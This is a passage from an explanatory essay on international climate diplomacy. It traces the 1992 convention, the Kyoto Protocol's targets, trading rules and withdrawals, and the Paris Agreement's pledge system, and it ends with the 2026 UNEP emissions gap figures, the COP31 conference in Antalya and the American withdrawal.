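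The duties in Article 4 follow the same division. All members must compile inventories of their emissions and adopt programmes to limit them. The industrialised states and the former communist states of Europe, listed in Annex I, must also adopt policies "with the aim of" returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The target date of 2000 appears in a different subparagraph, as something that "would contribute" to the objective. Many governments missed this target, but doing so did not break the treaty.

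Unlike the ozone treaty, the climate convention gave developing countries neither a deadline nor a budget. Under Article 4.7, how far they carry out their duties depends on how much money and technology rich countries provide, but no article fixes a sum.

### The Berlin Mandate and the Senate

Members of the convention held their first meeting in Berlin in the spring of 1995 and concluded that the existing duties of industrialised countries were "not adequate". They adopted the Berlin Mandate, which opened negotiations on a protocol for the years after 2000. *Global Climate Change* (Morrissey, 1996), a briefing for the US Congress, reproduces the text. Negotiators were to set numerical limits for Annex I countries, with 2005, 2010 and 2020 as possible dates, and to "not introduce any new commitments" for other countries.

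Developing countries had insisted on this exemption. According to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*, they argued that the industrialised countries bore the historical responsibility, that their priority was to end poverty, and that they were less able to pay. In making these arguments, they did not dispute the danger. The small island states, which stood to lose territory, proposed the steepest cut, 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2005, and asked for it only from Annex I countries.

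In Geneva in July 1996, most ministers endorsed the IPCC's second assessment and went beyond its wording. They declared that the continued rise in greenhouse gases "will lead to dangerous interference with the climate system" and called for legally binding targets, which the United States supported for the first time. Russia and the oil exporters' organisation OPEC objected to the declaration outright. The ministers also repeated the IPCC's finding that holding concentrations at twice their pre-industrial level would eventually require global emissions to fall below half their level at the time. Because this finding concerns the world total, it is compatible both with rich countries cutting first, as the Berlin Mandate required, and with the complaint that they could not reach such a total alone.

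The US Senate voted on that complaint on 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, sponsored the resolution with 63 colleagues. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) stated that the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for Annex I countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. The resolution passed 95 to 0, according to the NZ Herald. It had no legal force, but the US constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to approve a treaty.

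No protocol that set new limits for industrialised countries could satisfy both the Berlin Mandate and the Senate. The mandate ruled out new commitments for China and India, while the Senate's first condition required them if industrialised countries accepted new limits. A protocol with no new limits for anyone would have met that condition, but the purpose of the talks was to strengthen the limits on industrialised countries. Delegates could resolve the conflict only by rewriting the mandate, which they had adopted by consensus and could hardly change against the wishes of the countries it protected.

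Some senators thought the gap smaller than it looked. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Byrd said he did not want identical cuts from everyone. He would accept modest first steps from poorer countries, adjusted to their level of development, if those steps were binding and began at once. John Kerry of Massachusetts read the "same compliance period" as allowing a poor country several more years if it needed them. On that reading, a limit on the growth of China's emissions might have been enough. But at Kyoto, China, India and others objected even to an article that would have let developing countries volunteer for targets, and the chairman dropped it on the last night. The objectors reasonably feared that developing countries would soon be expected to volunteer.

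Senators who voted together disagreed about the science. Hagel told the Senate that scientists had "not even come close to definitively concluding that we have a problem". Byrd thought humans were probably warming the planet and that this justified immediate action, but he called the exemption agreed in Berlin a "fundamental blunder". Kerry remarked on the "strange hybrid" of supporters and said the science was not at issue in the resolution. In the ten-country example, Hagel's position is close to that of the doubting country, and Byrd's to that of the countries that want a treaty but will not cut alone. Better evidence might have changed Hagel's mind, but it would not have answered Byrd's objection to the exemption.

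Byrd was also right about where emissions were heading. He warned that China would increase its coal use by 111 per cent between 1995 and 2015, and its coal use nearly tripled. Hagel expected China to overtake the United States as the largest emitter by 2015, and it did so around 2006. Developing countries could reply, just as factually, that in 1997 the average American emitted about 20 tonnes of CO2 a year and the average Indian about one.

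### Targets, trading and penalties

Delegates set the targets by bargaining over what each government would accept. A conference draft published by the UNFCCC, the convention's secretariat, aimed for an overall cut of 6 per cent below 1990 levels, which the final text lowered to at least 5 per cent. Annex B of the *Kyoto Protocol* (1997) lists the countries' limits, which apply to average emissions from 2008 to 2012 so that a single cold winter or recession would not determine whether a country complied.

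| Change from the base year, 2008–2012 | Countries |
|---|---|
| −8 per cent | European Community and its 15 members, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Lithuania, Monaco, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Switzerland |
| −7 per cent | United States |
| −6 per cent | Canada, Hungary, Japan, Poland |
| −5 per cent | Croatia |
| 0 | New Zealand, Russia, Ukraine |
| +1 per cent | Norway |
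| +8 per cent | Australia |
| +10 per cent | Iceland |

The base year is 1990 for most countries. Several former communist states chose an earlier year, before their industries collapsed, and any country could use 1995 for three groups of industrial gases. The targets cover six gases, each converted to the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming over a century. A country's total allowance, its "assigned amount", is its base-year emissions multiplied by its target and by five years. Japan emitted about 1.26 billion tonnes in its base year, so it could emit an average of 94 per cent of that each year, or about 5.9 billion tonnes over the five years.

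The European Community's members divided their common 8 per cent cut among themselves, and the European Commission's *COM(2001) 579* (2001) set out the arrangement for joint ratification. Germany took on a cut of 21 per cent and Britain 12.5, France had only to hold its emissions steady, and Spain, Greece and Portugal could increase theirs by 15, 25 and 27 per cent. Within Europe, then, governments did agree on who should do more. It helped that Germany had closed much of East Germany's heavy industry after reunification and that British power stations were switching from coal to gas, so both countries had already made part of their cuts for other reasons.

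American negotiators won the flexibility they wanted. Under emissions trading, a country that emits less than its allowance can sell the remainder. If avoiding a tonne of emissions costs 60 dollars in Japan and 20 in Poland, a sale at 40 leaves each side 20 dollars better off and total emissions unchanged. Under joint implementation, an industrialised country earns credits by paying for a project in another country that has a target. The Clean Development Mechanism does the same for projects in developing countries.

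The Clean Development Mechanism was the closest thing to a side payment in the Protocol, since it sent money to countries such as China and India for cutting emissions. But unlike under the ozone fund, each credit let the buyer emit a tonne more at home, so the payment changed where emissions were cut but not the total cut. If the project would have gone ahead anyway, total emissions rose. Martin Cames and colleagues (2016), in *How Additional Is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, judged 85 per cent of the projects they examined unlikely to have produced real cuts of the size claimed.

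Members agreed on the penalties in Marrakesh in 2001. A country that exceeded its allowance would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess, submit a plan for making up the shortfall, and lose the right to sell allowances. A committee with an enforcement branch applied the rules, and it used its powers against countries with poor record-keeping. In 2008, for example, it suspended Greece from trading for some months.

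The penalty for excess emissions was much weaker than it looked, because each country negotiated its own next allowance. A government 100 million tonnes over its limit would lose 130 million tonnes from that allowance, but it could demand a looser target to compensate or refuse a new target. Members could not tighten targets collectively, as they could under the ozone treaty, because changing a country's target required its written consent. Kyoto also had no trade restrictions on non-members. The convention itself discourages these, since under its terms climate measures should not be disguised restrictions on trade.

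### The American refusal and the vetoes it created

President Clinton's government signed the Protocol in November 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, which was clearly going to reject it. Byrd (1998), in *Global Climate Change*, told his colleagues that six senators, including Hagel and Kerry, had followed the talks in Kyoto. Bush (2001), in *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol*, opposed the treaty because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. These reasons matched the two conditions in the Senate's resolution. The 80 percent refers to population; the countries with targets had about a fifth of the world's people but produced roughly two thirds of its CO2 from fossil fuels in 1990. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research and advocacy group, called Bush's charge against India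 false in *George Bush*.

In June 2001 Bush accepted the US National Academy of Sciences' finding that human activity had caused much of the rise in greenhouse gases. But in *Remarks on Global Climate Change*, Bush (2001) said that nobody could tell how much of the warming was natural or what level of it would be dangerous, and he called Kyoto's targets arbitrary. He was disputing the size of the hazard, and his objections had some basis in the treaties, since Article 2 never defined a dangerous level and delegates had haggled over the targets. When a reporter asked a year later whether the president agreed that humans were responsible for global warming, his spokesman replied that the president considered it a serious issue (White House, *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer*, 2002).

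European governments decided to go ahead without the United States. The Christian Science Monitor's *US climate policy alarms Europe* reported that the French environment minister had protested in writing to Washington, and the Commission proposed ratification that autumn. For the treaty to enter into force, at least 55 countries had to ratify it, including Annex I countries with 55 per cent of that group's CO2 emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent. Australia, with 2.1 per cent, also pulled out in 2002, when Prime Minister John Howard said that a treaty without the United States and developing countries would cost Australian jobs. The remaining Annex I countries accounted for 61.8 per cent.

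Japan had 8.5 per cent and Russia 17.4, so either of them could now stop the treaty by staying out. Both used this position. In Bonn in July 2001 members allowed Japan to count carbon absorbed by its forests for nearly 4 of the 6 percentage points it had promised to cut, and four months later they almost doubled Russia's forest allowance. The threshold thus did some of what the ten-country example predicts, since it made two countries' decisions count, but it also let those countries demand concessions for joining.

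Russia's ratification shows more clearly than any other case that a country's willingness to join did not depend on its belief in the hazard. In May 2004 the Russian Academy of Sciences advised President Vladimir Putin that the Protocol had no scientific basis, and his economic adviser campaigned against it. Russia ratified it that November anyway. Its emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990, so a target of staying at the 1990 level cost it nothing and gave it allowances to sell. The European Union had also just agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Putin said publicly that this would help the Protocol's prospects. The treaty took effect on 16 February 2005.

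Canada ratified the protocol in 2002 and then let its emissions rise. By 2009 they were about 17 per cent above 1990 levels, against a target of 6 per cent below. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said that meeting the target would mean buying about 14 billion Canadian dollars' worth of foreign credits, and that a treaty without the United States and China could not work. The withdrawal took effect after a year's notice, on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended, and Canada faced no penalty.

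| Who objected | The science | The sharing of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries, 1995 | Accepted | Rich countries caused the problem and should act first |
| Hagel, 1997 | Disputed that there was a problem | Exemption unfair, cost too high |
| Byrd, 1997 | Accepted as a basis for action | Developing countries must be bound from the start |
| Bush, 2001 | Accepted the human role in rising gases, disputed the size of the danger | Exemption unfair, cost too high |
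| Howard, 2002 | Not part of his case | Competitors had no targets |
| Russian Academy of Sciences, 2004 | Disputed | Its government ratified at no cost |
| Canada, 2011 | Not part of its case | Credits too expensive, largest emitters not bound |

The table records only the reasons politicians gave publicly, and they can cite cost when they privately doubt the science, or the reverse. The oil exporters are the hardest to place because they contested both the IPCC's findings and the targets, and their income depended on the fuels the treaty was meant to reduce. Still, every government that refused or left the Protocol complained about who had to pay, while the clearest official rejection of the science came from advisers in a country that joined.

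### How much the Protocol reduced emissions

On paper, the countries that stayed in the protocol did better as a group than they had promised. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016), examined the final accounts of the 36 countries that took part in full and found that their emissions averaged about 24 per cent below base-year levels. Nine of them, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted more than their targets allowed but bought credits to cover the difference, so all 36 complied.

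The average hides very different histories. The figures below exclude forests and other land use.

| Country or group | Target | Average emissions, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| European Community (15 members) | −8 per cent | −12 per cent |
| Japan | −6 per cent | +1 per cent |
| Russia | 0 | −33 per cent |
| Ukraine | 0 | −57 per cent |
| New Zealand | 0 | +20 per cent |
| Australia (ratified in 2007) | +8 per cent | +30 per cent |
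| United States (never ratified) | −7 per cent | +10 per cent |
| Canada (withdrew) | −6 per cent | +19 per cent |

Australia met its target even though its emissions from energy and farming rose by 30 per cent. A clause it had obtained at Kyoto let it include emissions from land clearing in its 1990 baseline, and it had cleared a great deal of forest that year and much less since.

Russia and Ukraine account for most of the overall fall in emissions, and neither had a serious climate policy in the 1990s. Shishlov and his co-authors calculate that the 36 countries beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. They attribute 2.2 billion of this to "hot air", the surplus allowances that former communist countries received because negotiators had based their targets on emissions from before their economies collapsed. The 2008 financial crisis then lowered output, and therefore emissions,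 in nearly all the other countries.

Economists have tried to separate the Protocol's effect from these events by estimating what each country would have emitted without a target. Nicole Grunewald and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso's *Did the Kyoto Protocol Fail?* (2016) compared countries with similar incomes and populations and found that those with targets emitted about 7 per cent less CO2. Nada Maamoun's *The Kyoto Protocol* (2019) also found a reduction of about 7 per cent, by comparing each country with a combination of countries without targets whose emissions had previously moved in the same way. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler's *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2017) used a similar method and found little evidence of any effect among the large emitters. The choice of comparison countries matters a great deal. Few countries without targets resemble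 Germany or Japan, and those that do, chiefly the United States, were also affected by the treaty's politics.

Emissions cut at home can also be replaced by emissions abroad. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) measured the CO2 that 40 countries emitted and the CO2 released in making the goods they consumed. Governments that care about the climate are more likely to ratify, which would exaggerate the treaty's apparent effect. To correct for this, they predicted ratification from whether a country had joined the International Criminal Court, which reflects its willingness to join treaties but should not itself change emissions. They found that targets reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but left consumption footprints unchanged, because countries imported more of what they used. Byrd had warned the Senate of roughly this, though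 he expected factories to move, and imports can rise without that.

Even on the favourable estimate, a 7 per cent reduction lowered global greenhouse gas emissions by only about 1.5 per cent, because the 36 countries produced about a fifth of the total during the target period. Annual global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose by about 55 per cent between 1990 and 2013, mostly in countries that had no target under Kyoto.

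Members agreed in Doha in December 2012 on a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take on new targets. The remaining countries with targets, mainly the European Union's members and Australia, produced well under a fifth of the world's emissions. The amendment setting these targets needed 144 ratifications and took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

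## Paris: national pledges and the gap they leave

When the second round of Kyoto targets took legal effect at the end of 2020, most governments had already been working for four years under a different kind of treaty, the Paris Agreement of December 2015. It set a limit on warming, which neither the 1992 convention nor the Kyoto Protocol had done, and left each country to decide its own contribution. This design grew out of an earlier conference that had failed.

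### Copenhagen and the turn to pledges

In Bali in 2007, the convention's members gave themselves two years to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first targets. More than a hundred heads of state and government came to Copenhagen in December 2009 to conclude the deal, but the drafts still had competing versions of most of the important passages. Positions had hardly moved since 1997. The United States would not accept a binding target unless China did, China and India refused to accept one at all, and developing countries generally wanted industrialised countries to accept new targets under Kyoto.

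On the last evening, President Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a short text, the Copenhagen Accord, which some twenty other governments then accepted. They recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Industrialised countries would submit targets for 2020, developing countries would submit lists of planned measures, and rich countries would aim to raise 100 billion dollars a year for poor countries by 2020. The leaders set no limit on the world's total emissions and no rule for dividing one among countries.

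The full conference did not adopt the Copenhagen Accord. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan, Tuvalu and a few other countries refused a text that a small group had written without them. The convention's members have never agreed on a voting rule for such decisions, so they decide by consensus, and the conference could only "take note" of the document.

Countries still made pledges. The United States offered a cut of about 17 per cent below its 2005 level by 2020. China offered to reduce the CO2 it emits per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent, and India made a smaller pledge of the same kind. Neither China nor India had ever put a number on its emissions in an international negotiation. A year later, in Cancún, the members formally adopted the 2°C limit and noted the pledges, overriding an objection from Bolivia. In 2010 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) also began publishing the Emissions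 Gap Report, an annual comparison of what countries had pledged with what the limit required.

Governments spent the next five years turning this improvisation into a treaty. In Durban in 2011 they agreed that the new instrument would be "applicable to all Parties", which ended the exemption that developing countries had won in Berlin. In Warsaw in 2013 they conceded that contributions would be "nationally determined", so that nobody could assign China or India a target. By the end of the Paris conference more than 180 countries had submitted plans with targets they had set themselves, without negotiation.

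### What the Paris Agreement makes binding

Under Article 2, members aim to hold warming to "well below 2°C" above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The lower figure was a victory for the small island states. Delegates adopted it before they knew what meeting it would require, and in the same decision asked the IPCC to find out. The IPCC answered in a special report in 2018.

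Governments knew that the pledges fell short. In the decision that accompanied the Agreement, they noted "with concern" that the plans would lead to emissions of about 55 billion tonnes in 2030, when a path to 2°C called for 40 billion. They approved the limit and recorded the 15-billion-tonne shortfall on the same evening, but made no country responsible for any part of it.

The Agreement is a treaty in international law, and some of its duties are strict. Most of these concern procedure.

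| Subject | What members must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| National pledge (Article 4) | Submit one every five years and explain it | Its size, form and sectors |
| Carrying it out (Article 4) | Pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" the pledge | Whether the country achieves it |
| Raising it (Article 4) | Make each new pledge a "progression" on the last | Who judges whether it is one |
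| Rich countries' lead (Article 4) | Nothing; they "should" adopt economy-wide targets | Everything |
| Reporting (Article 13) | Submit emissions inventories and accounts of progress for expert review | Any consequence of a poor review |
| Money (Article 9) | Rich countries provide finance to developing ones | How much, and each country's share |
| Collective review (Article 14) | Take stock of the world's progress every five years from 2023 | Which countries must make up the shortfall |

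The "should" in the fourth row replaced a "shall" that nearly stopped the conference. American officials found the "shall" on the final afternoon. Secretary of State John Kerry, who had spoken in the 1997 Senate debate, told the French hosts that he could not accept it, because a binding emissions target would need the Senate's approval. An official then read out the change to "should" in a list of typographical corrections. Obama accepted the Agreement by executive action in September 2016, without a Senate vote. It took effect that November, less than a year after its adoption, compared with more than seven years for Kyoto.

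A country that misses its own target therefore breaks no rule, provided that it tried. A committee oversees compliance, but under Article 15 it must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that governments have limited discretion in setting their plans, and that each plan must be capable of contributing adequately to the temperature goal. The opinion is not binding, and it gives no formula for an adequate share. The Agreement itself has only the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, now qualified by "in the light of different national circumstances".

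In the ten-country example, where a cut costs 4 units and returns 1 to the country that makes it, voluntary pledges would produce only the cuts each country would have made anyway. Defenders of Paris expected repeated rounds to achieve more. If every government published its plan and reported on it, each could see that others were acting, and all could go a little further in the next round. The ozone treaty also relied on repeated review, but its members could vote for a tighter schedule that bound everyone, and its technology panel told them which industries could cut next. At Paris the members promised only to consider the collective result when they wrote their next pledges.

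### The gap in 2026

UNEP published its *Emissions Gap Report 2026* on 21 October, and the blog Desdemona Despair reprinted much of the executive summary as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. The 2025 figures are little evidence that emissions have peaked. Fossil fuel emissions rose slightly, but land-use emissions fell enough to offset the rise, partly because there were fewer wildfires.

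For the first time, UNEP treats it as certain that warming will exceed 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree. In its "lowest possible" overshoot scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, with a 66 per cent chance of staying within that range and about a 50 per cent chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. This requires removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air over the century, and UNEP is unsure whether that is feasible. The table compares the cuts in two scenarios with those countries have pledged, with ranges across the modelled pathways in brackets.

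| Change in emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All national pledges kept | −5 to −8 per cent | −11 to −15 per cent | No estimate |
| Warming below 2°C | −11 per cent (0 to −23) | −24 per cent (−9 to −51) | −37 per cent (−26 to −73) |
| Lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | −18 per cent (−15 to −36) | −45 per cent (−30 to −60) | −69 per cent (−60 to −76) |

The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes a year against the lowest-overshoot scenario and 6 billion against the 2°C scenario, even if countries also keep the pledges they made conditional on foreign help. Both scenarios hold warming below 2°C, the second with a peak of about 1.9°C. A government that stresses the first half of Article 2 can thus accept the agreed goal and see a shortfall less than half as large as the one a Pacific island state sees. The ranges are also wide enough that the pledged cut of 11 to 15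 per cent falls within the 2°C range for 2035, though near its weak end.

UNEP and Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from an independent research group, each project the warming that follows by 2100.

| What governments do | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Keep their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6–2.7°C | 2.6°C |
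| Also meet every net-zero target they have announced | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

The two estimates are not wholly independent, since UNEP drew on the tracker's 2025 data. UNEP's 2.7°C, which Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026) reports, counts only the unconditional pledges. Including the conditional pledges, which poorer countries have offered in exchange for money, lowers the estimate to 2.6°C. The first two rows differ little because the pledges for the next ten years require hardly more of governments than they are already doing. Most of the promised improvement comes from net-zero targets for the middle of the century, when few of today's leaders will still be in office.

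Two gaps appear to have narrowed since last year without a matching cut in emissions. One, often called the implementation gap, is the difference between what countries have pledged and what their current policies will deliver. The Mail & Guardian reports that it shrank largely because UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculations with a projection of American policies when the United States left the Agreement.

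The Biden administration had pledged to cut emissions to at least 61 per cent below their 2005 level by 2035, and the country had managed 17 per cent, according to Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). American emissions in 2005, net of what forests absorbed, were about 6.6 billion tonnes. The pledge would have brought them down to about 2.6 billion, whereas staying at 17 per cent below would leave them near 5.5 billion. While the pledge counted, the difference of some 2.9 billion tonnes was the American implementation gap, the part of the pledge that policy did not support. Once the pledge no longer counted, that gap fell to zero, but the world's total pledge became weaker and so widened the gap between pledges and the temperature limit.

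That second gap also looks smaller, in this case because UNEP changed its benchmark. Measured against the old scenarios, in which deep cuts began in 2020, the shortfall in 2035 would have been 25 billion tonnes. Because those cuts never happened, UNEP adopted a benchmark that starts in 2025 and allows more warming. This lowered the shortfall to 16 billion tonnes without any reduction in projected emissions.

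The convention's secretariat publishes lower figures for the pledges. Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports that the secretariat's October synthesis of 154 countries' plans put the cut by 2035 at 6 per cent, or 9 per cent with conditional pledges, against the 60 per cent needed for 1.5°C. The secretariat counts from 2019, when emissions were lower, so the same level in 2035 is a smaller cut. Its 60 per cent figure also comes from the older generation of pathways.

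### Whether Paris helped

In 2015, before the Agreement, analysts expected much more warming than they do now. UNEP estimated in its *Emissions Gap Report 2015* that that year's pledges implied warming of 3 to 3.5°C. Projections under current policies have since dropped by about 1°C, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*. The table compares these estimates with those in UNEP's three latest reports. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025), and the first entry for 2015 is the 2025 projection plus this 1°C.

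| Year of the projection | Warming under current policies | Warming if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 3.8°C | 3–3.5°C |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6–2.7°C |

The Agreement did not require governments to promise net zero, but such promises have gone from covering none of the world's emissions in 2015 to about 70 per cent today, according to IISD's *New NDCs Narrow Emissions Gap But Gap Remains Large*. Renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than forecasters expected in 2015, and solar power seven times faster, according to UNEP's report, as covered in Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). UNEP also reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions. Bill Hare, head of the think tank Climate Analytics, credits the Agreement with steering "countries'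 policies and public expectations", as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

It is hard to tell how much of this the treaty caused, because there is no comparable world without it. The cost of clean energy is the best example. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from a new large solar plant cost about 42 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about 4 in 2024. Most of that fall, measured in cents, came before Paris, when German subsidies created a market and Chinese manufacturers learned to supply it. The cost has since fallen by roughly two thirds, and the Agreement may have helped by convincing investors that demand would last.

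Some of the old projections were also too high to begin with. Analysts who forecast 4 or 5°C of warming assumed that coal use would keep growing as it had in the 2000s, but China's coal boom was already slowing by 2014. Growth in total greenhouse gas emissions has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year up to 2015 to 0.8 per cent since, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). But the later period includes the pandemic, and the slowdown began before the first pledges were due.

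In terms of the ten-country example, cheap solar and wind power have brought the cost of cutting emissions from electricity down from about 4 units towards 0.5, and countries now build them for their own benefit. Steel, cement, aviation and shipping remain nearer to 4. This would explain why projections improved after 2015 and why the improvement has slowed.

The core of the case against Paris is that progress has slowed. Climate Action Tracker finds that collective action has essentially stalled for five years. It projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, the same as in its updates from 2021 to 2024 and slightly above last year's 2.6°C. Climate Analytics, Hare's organisation, helps to produce these figures. UNEP's most hopeful projection, which includes net-zero targets, was 2.2°C five years ago, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026), and is 2.1°C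 now. Part of the drop between 2024 and 2025 came from a change of method, and this year's rise in the projection based on pledges came from the American exit and upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

The five-yearly cycle of pledges was supposed to prevent this gap. UNEP head Inger Andersen said in 2025 that governments had "had three attempts" to deliver on Paris and had missed each time. By the end of September that year, only 60 countries had submitted or announced a pledge for 2035, and none of the G20 economies had strengthened its 2030 target. Nation Thailand reports that China's pledge to cut emissions by at least 7 per cent looked easy to meet, and that Russia and Turkey promised smaller cuts than their existing energy policies would deliver.

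A target weaker than current policy appeals to a government because the government cannot miss it and can offer more in the next round. India is a milder example of the problem. It met part of its 2030 pledge by 2025, while Climate Action Tracker rated its efforts "highly insufficient" (Dinakar, 2025, *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit*). Both judgments can be correct, because the first compares India with its own promise and the second with a share of the effort that the analysts calculated and India never accepted.

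The Paris Agreement probably sped up a change that technology had already begun, though nobody can measure well by how much. It did much less for the cuts that remain expensive. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

### From Dubai to Antalya

Governments completed the first of the Agreement's five-yearly reviews in Dubai in December 2023, at COP28, the convention's 28th annual conference of the parties. In their decision, they called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". It was the first such decision to name the main cause of warming, 31 years after the convention. They also set goals of tripling renewable capacity and doubling the rate of efficiency improvements by 2030. The decision did not specify how much of this each country should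 do.

The next two conferences tried to settle who would pay and how the transition would happen. In Baku in 2024, rich countries agreed to lead in raising at least $300 billion a year by 2035, though developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. In Belém in 2025, delegates promised to triple adaptation finance by 2035. More than 80 countries wanted a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but the final text did not include one.

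COP31 opened in Antalya on 9 November 2026, with Türkiye as host and, unusually, Australia in charge of the negotiations. It ended on 22 November, two days late, and Reuters called it the longest UN climate conference on record, according to Khaama Press' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Deal Amid Fossil Fuel Disputes*. The presidencies had proposed two cover decisions, which sum up a conference's political message, and called the pair the Antalya Pact, but delegates adopted neither.

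Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the last draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal, acknowledged that warming would exceed it within years, and warned that the remaining carbon budget was shrinking fast. For remedies, the draft included goals to raise electricity to 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035 and to expand the capture and storage of CO2 to billions of tonnes, but it did not mention fossil fuels.

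Vasilopoulos wrote in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* that the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama, Belize, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected the text. They objected that it retreated from what everyone had accepted in Dubai. The EU also thought the passages on carbon capture could imply that the technology can replace emissions cuts. Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia had opposed any explicit reference to phasing out fossil fuels. The Saudi negotiator argued that Arab states had caused less than 2 per cent of historical emissions and that industrialised countries should carry the main burden.

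Developing countries had a separate complaint about finance. The final draft dropped a target of at least 120 billion dollars a year for adaptation by 2035, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Ends Without Global Climate Agreement* (2026). The Belém promise to triple adaptation finance still stands, but it has no definite size because delegates could not agree on the baseline. Some activists suspected the EU of using the fossil fuel issue as a "smokescreen" to avoid commitments on finance. The suspicion is hard to test. The EU did resist putting a new work programme on climate finance on the formal agenda, according to the Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). But the EU had also been demanding language on fossil fuels for years.

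Murat Kurum, the Turkish president of the conference, told the closing session that delegates had not adopted the decisions because there was no consensus, as quoted in Slovenske novice's *Drama na podnebni konferenci*. The Pact "has no standing", according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Some reports nonetheless treat its contents as results of the summit. The electricity target is the most likely source of confusion, because more than 90 countries did sign a voluntary pledge of that kind outside the negotiations. The other members of the convention have agreed to nothing on the subject.

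Delegates adopted decisions under separate agenda items, including one on the climate finance programme and a three-year extension of the programme on helping workers and communities through the transition. Talks on the programme for cutting emissions ended without a decision after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft. The Agreement's timetable still stands, with the second collective review due in 2028 and a new round of pledges after it.

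António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said afterwards that there might be no consensus in the negotiating room but there was "no ambiguity in the science", according to allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft*. The text partly supports him, since the last draft kept the passages on overshoot and the shrinking carbon budget, and the reported objections were about fuels, technology and money. But an oil-exporting state may find it easier to accept a warning than to dispute it when it creates no obligation. In 2018 Saudi Arabia, Russia, Kuwait and the United States refused to let a conference "welcome" the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C, which had awkward implications for fossil fuels.

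### The American withdrawal

The United States sent no delegation to Antalya, so it had no direct part in the breakdown. President Donald Trump has taken the country out of the Paris Agreement twice. The first withdrawal took effect in November 2020 and lasted 107 days, until President Joe Biden rejoined. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, after the one-year wait that Article 28 requires. The Agreement still had 194 parties in September, according to ESG Today's *Goal to Limit Climate Change to 1.5°C Out of Reach*.

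The US withdrawal from the 1992 convention, a separate treaty, is less settled. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave the convention, the IPCC and more than 60 other international bodies. Withdrawal from the convention also takes effect only a year after formal notice, so the United States was still legally a member when the Antalya conference ended and could not leave before January 2027. In October Scripps News described the administration as "working to remove" the country from UN climate work.

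Leaving the convention would be harder to reverse than leaving Paris. Only members of the convention can join the Agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin the convention first. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, but lawyers disagree on whether that approval would still count. If it would not, rejoining would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

The IPCC has no treaty to withdraw from, so the American order amounts to a decision not to attend, contribute or pay. A later government could reverse it by sending a delegation. American officials had already missed the panel's plenary in Hangzhou in February 2025.

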